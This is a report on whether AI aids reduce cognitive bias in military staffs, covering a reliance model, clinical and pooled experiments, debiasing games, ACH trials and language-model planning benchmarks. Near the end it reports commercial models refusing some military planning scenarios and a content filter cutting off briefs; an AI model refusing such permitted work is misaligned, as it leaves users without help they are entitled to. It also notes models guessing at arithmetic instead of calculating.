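Team accuracy = h[1 − (1 − a_R)w] + (1 − h)a_W r

The staff alone would score h, so the team beats the staff only if the errors that advice corrects, (1 − h)a_W r, exceed the errors that it introduces, h(1 − a_R)w.

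In 100 such estimates, with h = 0.70, a_R and a_W both 0.80, w = 0.10 and r = 0.50, the staff starts with 70 right answers. The AI contradicts 14 of them, and the staff gives up a tenth of those, leaving 68.6. Of the 30 wrong answers, the AI offers a correction for 24 and the staff accepts 12. The team scores 80.6 per cent, compared with 70 for the staff alone and 80 for the AI alone.

The narrow margin over the AI depends on the difference between w and r. A staff that always followed the AI would score 80, and one that ignored it would score 70. If the staff followed right and wrong advice equally often, it would score between the two. To beat both, it has to tell right advice from wrong, which is roughly how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance. Urging officers to trust the AI more would not achieve this, because it would probably raise w as well as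 r.

A fixed rule for combining human and AI judgments can't guarantee that the team gains. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules that turn two sets of well-calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, such as "go with whoever is more certain". They proved that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. Their result doesn't rule out an arrangement in which one party only catches the other's obvious errors.

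A better staff has less to gain from an aid. If the staff in the example were right 95 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, wrong advice would turn 1.9 correct answers in 100 into errors, and right advice would correct two errors. The staff would have to read 100 recommendations, and its accuracy would rise by a tenth of a percentage point.

### When the AI makes the same mistakes

The first example assumed the AI was as accurate on the questions the staff got wrong as on those it got right. Suppose instead that both tend to fail on the same questions, so a_W falls to 0.50 and a_R rises to 0.93. The AI's overall accuracy is still about 80 per cent, so a test of the AI alone would show no difference. But it now gives the right answer on only 15 of the staff's 30 errors, and the staff accepts 7.5 of those answers. The team scores about 77 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone.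 Even a staff that always knew whom to believe could reach only 85 per cent, compared with 94 in the first example.

Real data show this pattern. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system and then made a final decision. Their counts are enough to calculate every term in the model, and the table shows the results for three of the studies. The team scores are as observed, and include a few cases where a clinician's final answer differed from both their first answer and the AI's.

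| Case | h | a_R | a_W | w | r | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, independent errors | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Example, shared errors | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Knee scans | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Heart traces | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bowel videos | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

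In all seven studies the AI was less accurate on the cases that the clinicians first got wrong, though in two of them the gap was under four percentage points. Clinicians and AI together beat either alone in only three. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians fell short of the AI because they rejected too much correct advice. In those four studies the clinicians rejected at least 84 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer, but also 59 to 84 per cent of the advice that would have corrected a wrong one.

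A staff and its AI might share errors because they read the same reports, so that a feint that deceives the intelligence officer also deceives the AI. Training could also cause shared errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that a model trained on what doctors write may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead them. The paper adds that two reasoners can both show a bias such as anchoring and still fail on different cases, so measuring how much their errors overlap requires testing both on the same cases.

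For numerical estimates, such as crossing times, correlation measures how much an officer's errors overlap with a machine's. If the two are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of c, averaging their estimates reduces the mean squared error to (1 + c)/2 of its original value, or half if the errors are independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found a correlation of 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. By this formula, averaging would remove about 2 per cent of the error in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. Some of the overlap may come from events that surprise everybody.

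Byun and Wilder also tried instructing the model to think differently from people. A contrarian prompt lowered the first correlation to 0.50 and the second to −0.34, but no other prompt made a correlation negative. Where the correlation turned negative, the model's forecasts also became less accurate. A devil's advocate may therefore become more useful to a staff as it grows more independent, even while it is wrong more often.

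People can lose their independence as well. Shi and colleagues compared groups of three raters with language models on 3,957 questions, most of them about judging the behaviour of AI systems. Unaided groups were right on 62.5 per cent and the model Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but groups that saw its candidate answers were right only 20.6 per cent. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The researchers also tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and machine answers, but even the best rules scored slightly below the better single source on average.

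### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the time it takes to check advice. The National Academies committee cites a study in which people decided much more slowly when a system had similar confidence in several options. A staff that improves from 70 to 80 per cent may be worse off if it uses up the battalions' planning time to do so.

The model also treats the staff as one person with one first answer. In a real planning cell, the operations officer may be right and the chief of staff wrong, and the discussion determines whose view the staff adopts. Córdova and colleagues improved results by changing the discussion without supplying any answer, and the model cannot represent that kind of change.

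Many planning questions, unlike whether the enemy blew up the bridge, have no single right answer. A night crossing and a frontal attack may both succeed with different losses, and nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. Researchers can't calculate w or r for such a choice, but they can still apply the model to the factual estimates on which a plan rests, such as enemy strength or travel time.

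Unlike institutions, the model also counts all errors equally. Lehner and Yeo give an illustrative example from cancer screening in which using AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on an arbitrary scale, but the clinic's score drops to 0.15 once it includes blame. A review will usually uncover a cancer that a doctor missed because of the AI, but hardly anyone notices one that a doctor found because of it. A headquarters could face the same imbalance, since losing a battalion leads to an inquiry but avoiding an ambush does not.

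### What pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early attempt to measure the gains, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

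People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

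The two-choice model adds a simpler reason. For the team to beat both the person and the machine working alone, people who are weaker than the machine have to be much more willing to take its advice than people who are stronger, even if both groups judge that advice equally well. If errors are independent and people give up a tenth of the right answers that wrong advice contradicts, they would have to accept 59 per cent of the useful corrections in the hotel task but only 16 per cent in the bird task.

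These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and there was some reason to expect better results from newer ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, people with AI no longer did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern as in the earlier experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers).

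Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. For a staff, that might mean letting software calculate fuel and travel times while officers judge the enemy's intentions. However, researchers did not randomly assign the division of labour across these studies, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small checks by its authors. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular headquarters.

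Whether to compare the team with the AI alone or with the unaided staff depends on what a commander may delegate. If a person has to make the decision, the AI cannot be used alone, and a gain over the unaided staff is worth having. But a higher score does not show that anyone became less biased, since the 10.6 points gained in the first example could come from correcting errors caused by fatigue as easily as errors caused by confirmation bias.

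### Whether AI has reduced bias in real settings

In 2022 the National Academies committee wrote that nobody had yet shown that AI reduces or eliminates human decision bias in complex real-world settings, though people often assume it will. It also cited several older studies in which people were 30 to 60 per cent more likely to err when an AI system gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice.

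Research since then has not overturned that judgment. The strongest new result in AI's favour comes from Córdova and colleagues, because their model helped groups with a recognised failing, neglecting facts that only one member knows. But they tested strangers on an artificial hiring problem. The clinical studies used experts and realistic cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues cover a very wide range of tasks, but all of these measured accuracy rather than bias. Shi and colleagues used realistic tasks and found that people with assistance corrected fewer of the machine's errors.

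A study that could change the committee's conclusion would have to measure a bias directly, under working conditions. For example, researchers could give several staffs in a field exercise the same independent reports in different orders, provide half the staffs with an AI aid, and check whether the order affected estimates less among the staffs that had it.

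## Experiments on reducing bias through training, procedures and software

Intelligence agencies were trying to reduce their analysts' biases long before language models existed. Psychologists call any training, procedure or tool with this purpose debiasing. Some of these methods take an hour and need no AI, so a language model that improves an officer's judgment may still be a poor choice if a simpler method improves it more.

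### Training people with computer games

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for some of the best-known training experiments through its Sirius programme. According to *Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021), several teams independently developed educational games in two phases. Each phase covered three biases and included three rounds of tests.

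Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested one game from each phase. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players search for a missing neighbour and make judgments on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts on screen explain the biases, and players see how biased their own choices were and work through practice problems. The game covers explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances, believing oneself less biased than other people, and confirmation bias. The second covers judging probability by resemblance, assuming that others think as one does, and anchoring. Each game took about an hour, and a comparison group watched a half-hour video about the same biases.

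In Pittsburgh, 243 people completed the training session in the first experiment and 238 in the second. They took a bias test before and immediately after training, and about four in five took another online eight or 12 weeks later. The first experiment's game reduced bias scores by 46 per cent immediately and 35 per cent after eight weeks. The second's reduced them by 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent after 12 weeks. The videos reduced scores immediately by 19 per cent in the first experiment and 26 per cent in the second, and by about 20 per cent at both follow-ups.

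The video viewers were better at recognising biases and telling them apart. Immediately after training in the first experiment, they scored 69 out of 100 on this, compared with 59 for the players. Yet the players' own judgments had become less biased. Personal feedback and practice may explain the difference. An officer who knows the British or Swiss list of biases may not have learned to avoid them.

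The first experiment also tested whether the training carried over to new kinds of problem. Its measure of confirmation bias used six kinds, only three of which the game taught. Right after training, players improved by about the same amount on the taught kinds (0.78) and the untaught kinds (0.79), measured as the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.24 and 0.65 respectively. The gains on untaught problems are encouraging, but it is odd that they lasted better than the gains on taught ones. Everyone in these experiments received some training, so practice at taking the tests may account for part of the improvement, but it can't explain why the first game did better than its video.

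People who know they are being tested for bias may also be unusually careful. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested 290 graduate business students in France with a case in one of their ordinary classes. The students played the Terry Hughes game either before or after solving the case, and nobody told them that the two were connected.

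The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student led a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favoured racing. But two graphs, drawn to different scales, together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature. The first graph alone showed no clear pattern, so a student who wanted to race could easily stop there.

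Among the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained students. At that rate, training 100 students would prevent about 13 wrong choices, and about 59 students would still choose wrongly. The effect did not clearly fade with time. Among students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2 per cent raced, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who had played within the previous 11 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training also made students less confident in their answer, whichever they chose.

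Students chose their own training sessions, so the experiment was not randomised, and the trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Trained students were still less likely to race after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores. Among the 50 students who played the training game within a day before or after the case, half of the trained students raced, compared with 85.7 per cent of the untrained. The finding comes from a single field experiment, as the PsyPost article *Rewiring decision making* cautions. The students also worked alone, whereas a staff officer who wants to withdraw may have to persuade a chief of staff who wants to go ahead.

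### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have relied more on procedures than on games. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an eight-step procedure that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed to counter confirmation bias.

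Suppose an analyst has to judge whether the enemy will defend a bridge or blow it up. The analyst lists all the hypotheses, then the evidence that bears on them, and draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each report. Taking one report at a time, the analyst rates how well it fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes any reports that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they give no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another.

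In the fifth step, the analyst ranks the hypotheses by adding up the negative ratings in each column and ignoring the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely. The analyst then checks whether a different reading of a few critical reports would change the result, writes up the conclusions, and lists future events that would support or undermine them.

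Ignoring supporting evidence is meant to stop analysts from simply collecting reports that agree with them, but it can give strange results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives a numerical example that can be applied to the bridge. Five reports receive ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for a defence, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for a demolition. ACH adds up only the negative ratings, so defence scores −2, demolition scores −1, and demolition ranks first although almost nothing supports it. Suppose the odds start even, each of the four favourable reports doubles the odds of a defence, and the fifth divides them by four. By probability theory, the enemy is then four times as likely to defend the bridge as to blow it up.

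ACH also has no step for base rates, and its instructions do not define "consistent". Under a 2013 UK Ministry of Defence handbook, analysts instead score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Two analysts who say they used ACH may therefore have done different calculations.

### A trial with British analysts

Mandel and colleagues reported one half of a randomised trial, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reported the other. The British government and Canada's defence department helped to fund the work. The participants were 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem, while the other half worked in any way they liked and took the course afterwards.

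The problem concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictitious tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 traits, such as speaking a particular language or being under 40, was in each tribe. They also knew which of these traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, he was most likely a Conda (46 per cent probability), then a Dengo (31 per cent).

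| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 traits | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well traits separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Final answer matched own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

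Some totals for the untrained group are smaller because not everyone's notes or answers could be scored. The probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe.

ACH did make analysts much better at rating which traits were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. But better ratings did not lead to better answers. Just five of the 25 ACH users followed the instruction to count only contradictory evidence, and most of the others added up evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts usually did.

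The sizes of the tribes were decisive in this problem. An analyst who weighed all 12 traits perfectly but ignored population would have put the Acanda first, at 36 per cent, and the Conda second, at 33 per cent. Applying ACH more carefully would not necessarily have helped. If an analyst gave a tribe −2 for each trait on which 10 per cent of its members shared the man's position, −1 where 25 per cent did, and no penalty for anything higher, all four tribes would score −7. In the trial, 20 of the 25 analysts using ACH ranked at least two tribes as equally likely.

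A language model is an obvious tool for filling in a matrix. It might apply the scoring rule more consistently than a tired analyst, but the rule would still ignore base rates and supporting evidence.

The average error in analysts' probabilities was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, but in a group of 50 that difference could be chance, so the trial does not prove that ACH makes analysts less accurate. The trial also gave analysts the four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps them think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better with vague or deceptive reports. That is plausible for the scoring steps, but less so for the first step, generating hypotheses, which matters most when nobody has supplied a list.

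### Other tests of ACH

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a later experiment with vaguer evidence. In it, 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence included phrases such as "highly likely" and informants with different grades of reliability. People who used ACH software were no more consistent or logical than those who worked without a technique.

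Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. The structured method in the Iowa study, also ACH, reduced confirmation bias among participants without experience as analysts, but not among the former analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

Even the layout of the matrix may be unhelpful. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 students and staff at a British university two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. With the standard ACH layout, 62 per cent chose the answer that counting only supporting evidence would give. So did 67 per cent of those who read the same information as plain text, but only 39 per cent of those who saw the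 hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to assess one hypothesis at a time by reading across. If others replicate this result, software designers could adopt the change with very little effort or expense.

The same paper tested 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Two thirds of them weighed evidence on both sides, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 per cent followed ACH's recommendation and relied only on contradictory evidence. Almost all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied only on contradictory evidence did, but that group had just nine people.

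These results suggest that military analysts are less biased than the designers of ACH assumed. But they do not contradict the 1989 experiment with US Army analysts, because the Dutch participants received evidence that somebody else had already rated. The American analysts went wrong at that rating stage, when they decided how strongly each report supported or contradicted their theory.

Getting analysts to use a procedure is also difficult. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. An AI aid that adds steps to a staff's work could meet the same resistance.

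### Displays, warnings and arithmetic

Software can also change what people see without asking them to follow a new method. Morewedge and colleagues give an example that would suit a logistics officer. Replacing a 16 mile-per-gallon vehicle with a 20 mile-per-gallon one saves more fuel than replacing a 34 with a 50. This is hard to see in miles per gallon but obvious in gallons per 100 miles, where the first change saves 1.25 gallons and the second about 0.94. People judge such choices better when they see gallons per 100 miles. Showing them that figure requires no training, but it corrects only this one mistake.

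Displays may also affect confirmation bias. In a 2008 study by Cook and Smallman, cited in Dhami and colleagues (2019), graphical displays reduced the attention that naval personnel paid to confirming evidence. The result is unusually relevant because it involves software, military participants and a named bias. However, it concerns how people used evidence, and more balanced attention does not guarantee a better decision.

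Warnings alone seem less promising. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* cites an experiment from 2000 in which a warning message in decision-support software failed to reduce anchoring. A language model that warns an officer about anchoring might do no better unless it also provides something useful, such as a second estimate.

Who uses the software can matter as much as its design. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), students analysed evidence using a shared, computerised version of ACH. People working alone or in groups with mixed views showed substantially less bias than groups whose members started out agreeing. The study included only nine groups of three, but its result is a concern for a headquarters where most officers have had the same training and read the same estimate.

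Teaching people to arrange figures differently can also help. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* tested a short lesson in drawing a tree of counts. In the drone example, such a tree would divide the stretches of road into mined and clear, then divide each group into flagged and unflagged. Karvetski and Mandel report that only 53 per cent of analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they themselves had rated more probable before the lesson, compared with 83 per cent afterwards. Software could draw such trees automatically, but someone would still have to supply the right base rate.

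The largest improvement in the trial with British analysts came from arithmetic that Mandel and colleagues did after the analysts had finished. They first adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst answered 20, 30, 40 and 30, they would subtract five points from each. The adjustment reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, 61 per cent below the original figure.

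That figure makes the method look better than it is, because ignoring the evidence and answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given an error of only 13.5 points. After the first adjustment, the typical analyst still did slightly worse than that. The average of all 50 analysts' answers was clearly better, so they had some useful knowledge between them. Averaging only two or three people's answers produced most of the reduction in error.

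A brigade could copy this method by having three officers each make a private estimate and combining the estimates in a spreadsheet. This would not correct a bias that all three officers share. A trial of an AI aid should still include the method as a comparison, because any second opinion, human or machine, might improve on one person's estimate.

Debiasing has a reasonable record in other fields. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* reviewed 87 studies and found that 60 interventions had worked at least partly. The interventions included 33 technological methods and 36 cognitive strategies, such as considering the opposite. This is encouraging, but "at least partly" is a low standard, and researchers are less likely to publish failures.

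### Language models as critics

A language model could combine several of these methods. It could give personal feedback, as the games do, and argue against a particular plan while the staff is still discussing it. The group-chat experiment by Córdova and colleagues is the closest of these studies to that use. A model's help led more groups to choose the right job candidate, but the experiment scored the groups' final choices and did not separately measure confirmation bias or anchoring.

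Medicine has a similar gap. None of the studies in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, assessed whether AI reduces cognitive bias. The review still infers that AI models made bias less likely because they improved surgical decisions. This does not follow, because a model can improve decisions by supplying a measurement the surgeon lacked, and the surgeon may be just as biased in the next operation.

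Much of the literature on bias and AI deals mainly with biases that arise when people use AI, rather than with whether AI can offset the biases they already have. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined ten earlier reviews and found that they most often discussed how people trust, rely on and check a system's output. The paper cautions that its count reflects what reviewers write about, not how common the effects are.

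None of these experiments measured a named bias in a working military staff with and without an AI aid. The Sirius games reduced named biases, but in civilians and without AI. The ACH trials tested real analysts, but they worked alone and without a language model. Córdova and colleagues did test a language model, but on groups of strangers. The claim that AI will make a staff less biased therefore rests on results from different people, tasks and tools, which may not hold for a military staff using AI.

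The National Academies committee called for research on AI models that predict an individual's biases and adapt their responses. Such a model might suit the officers Cohen and colleagues studied, who erred in opposite directions. It would have to identify which way each officer tended to err, probably from a few decisions whose right answers nobody yet knew. Bias was easier to identify in the Sirius games, because their designers had written the problems and knew which answers were biased.

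## Tests of language models as planners and of their own biases

A language model is unlikely to correct a staff's biases if it has the same ones. One way to check whether it does is to test the model alone, with no officer to catch its mistakes or add to them. Since 2024, researchers have given models tasks such as planning an attack across a river, analysing a full set of orders and playing Russia in a crisis. Most of these tests measured the quality of the answers, and few looked for a particular bias.

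### How a planning assistant works

A model's training covers general doctrine but not the current mission, so somebody has to supply the orders as text. The simplest method is to put everything into the prompt. Small Wars Journal describes an assistant that the US Army's staff college had built this way by autumn 2025. It could take in 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 96,000 English words, which was enough for the exercise scenario, the relevant joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile probabilities.

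Larger collections need retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It also converts the officer's question, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, describes a German armed forces prototype from 2024 that could look up documents this way. If a fuel limit is in an annex whose wording doesn't resemble the question, the software may never pass it on. The model will then plan without it, and the omission is hard to spot in the finished plan.

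*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early system from the US Army Research Laboratory that used GPT-4 Turbo to write plans, tested them in a simulator and revised them when a person commented. The prompt contained the mission, the terrain, every unit's position and a few sentences of doctrine. In the scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model gave each unit one order, either to advance to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. A modified version of the video game StarCraft II then simulated the battle.

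Working from text and without feedback, COA-GPT took seconds to write plans that scored higher on average than those of earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, its best version scored 3.4 per cent lower on average than a human expert. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back over a bridge.

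COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units kept their first order to the end, while the expert could give new ones throughout. The scoring penalized those losses only lightly. A unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed scored zero overall, the same as a unit that never moved, and if it destroyed one enemy first it scored ten points. Gallitelli warns against judging plans by such numbers, citing the body count in Vietnam, where units exaggerated enemy casualties to please their superiors. Only 2 per cent of American commanders later called the count an effective measure.

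The feedback was the same two instructions every time. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second sent the scouts to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. A person therefore made some of the most important decisions in the plan. Scores rose and became more consistent, so GPT-4 Turbo could evidently carry out good advice, but the experiment did not test whether it would object to bad advice. The results also rest on only five plans per version. The simulator ran each plan ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the repeats added little information.

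### Ten battles and six officers

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with six serving officers on ten scenarios from a website for miniature wargames, with names, dates and places removed. The officers were two recently graduated second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service and two colonels with more than 32. The models and officers answered the same questions: they assessed both sides, proposed opening moves, adapted to a surprise such as a supply failure and explained the outcome.

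The researchers had written about 30 facts for each battle. Coders who did not know whether an answer came from a person or a model checked which facts it stated and which it contradicted. Precision (P) is the share of these statements that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the facts that the answer included. The researchers combined the two in a single score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Claude's precision of 0.92 and F1 of 0.874 imply a recall of about 0.83. For a typical battle, it would have stated about 25 of the 30 facts and contradicted about two.

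| Participant | F1 over ten battles |
|---|---|
| Higher-scoring captain | 0.893 |
| Colonels (average) | 0.879 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| o3 | 0.865 |
| Other captain (from the captains' average) | 0.861 |
| Second lieutenants (average) | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

Claude took less than a minute per scenario, while the second lieutenants took about two hours and 40 minutes. Everyone picked the winner of every battle, so the winners were probably easy to pick. Doumanas and colleagues judged the officers better at assessing terrain and what troops could realistically do. They thought Claude was better at tracing the later consequences of a decision and simulating a debate between specialists.

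The scores are close, but several features of the test may have helped the models. Each model answered every scenario five times, and only the fifth answer counted. The paper says in one place that the researchers decided this in advance, and in another that they chose the fifth answer because its reasoning was the most complete. Choosing it for that reason would inflate the models' scores. The scoring also favours long answers, because statements that neither match nor contradict a listed fact lose no points.

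Some of the "historical" battles never happened, including a 1977 battle between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the North German Plain and a 1969 Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. For those scenarios, a high score means that the model's answers matched a game designer's view of how the battle would have gone. Even for real battles, explaining a result is a different skill from choosing a plan, which is what a staff needs help with.

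### Analysing a full set of orders

Mission analysis is a harder test because the staff has to notice what matters in many documents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on it, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs the models had to write. Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs against them.

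Under the weighted score, a brief earns nine points for meeting a critical requirement, five for an important one and two for a minor one, and loses five or nine for specified mistakes. For example, a brief with two critical requirements and one important one can earn up to 23 points. If it meets one critical requirement and the important one but makes a five-point mistake, it scores (14 − 5)/23, or 0.39. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62 per cent of the items right. More reasoning time made little difference.

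The models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that combined several facts and 33 per cent of those that needed inference. At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one crisis, a document named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The models were weakest at working out what the commander would need to know and decide later, which is much of the purpose of mission analysis.

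Nobody knows whether a human staff would do better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. Four planners who graded a sample of the models' work often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement, so a staff might well miss many items too. The test shows that a fluent brief can leave out a great deal, and a tired officer who checks only what is written won't notice the omissions.

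Difficult ground and unequal forces also lower scores. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. When one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one, Claude scored 0.76, compared with 0.95 when the forces were closely matched. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, but the study did not test officers, who may also do worse in such battles. The three models that graded the answers were among the nine tested.

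Small models, which a headquarters might have to run on a laptop if it lost its network connection, did far worse. The best of the three that Li and colleagues tried, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, scored 0.22, and compressing it to run faster cut its score to 0.12. Phi-3 Mini dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best small models now.

Some models also refuse military planning tasks. In the *WARBENCH* tests, GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18 per cent of the scenarios. The commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote on one crisis and four out of five on another. In 2024, Weller and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4 partly because it had fewer restrictions on military questions. A staff needs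 to find out about these restrictions before a crisis, because a refusal halfway through planning causes a delay when time may be short.

### Arithmetic, maps and memory

In late May 2025 the US Army War College used the AI system Donovan in a week-long classified wargame. Barry and Wilcox reported afterwards, in *Centaur in Training*, that the Army still lacked an AI tool it could trust. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) write in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan guessed at calculations, reasoned poorly about geography and did not retain earlier work unless users managed its memory. The system ran on GPT-4o in an exercise that July. The contract paid for licences but not for improvements, so the faults remained.

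The arithmetic matters because movement tables require a lot of it. A column of 120 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart is about six kilometres long. At 20 kilometres an hour, its head covers a 60-kilometre road in three hours and its tail arrives 18 minutes later. A model that produces a plausible number instead of calculating might answer three hours and leave out the extra 18 minutes. Newer models can largely avoid this problem by writing and running a short program, but only if the planning system allows it.

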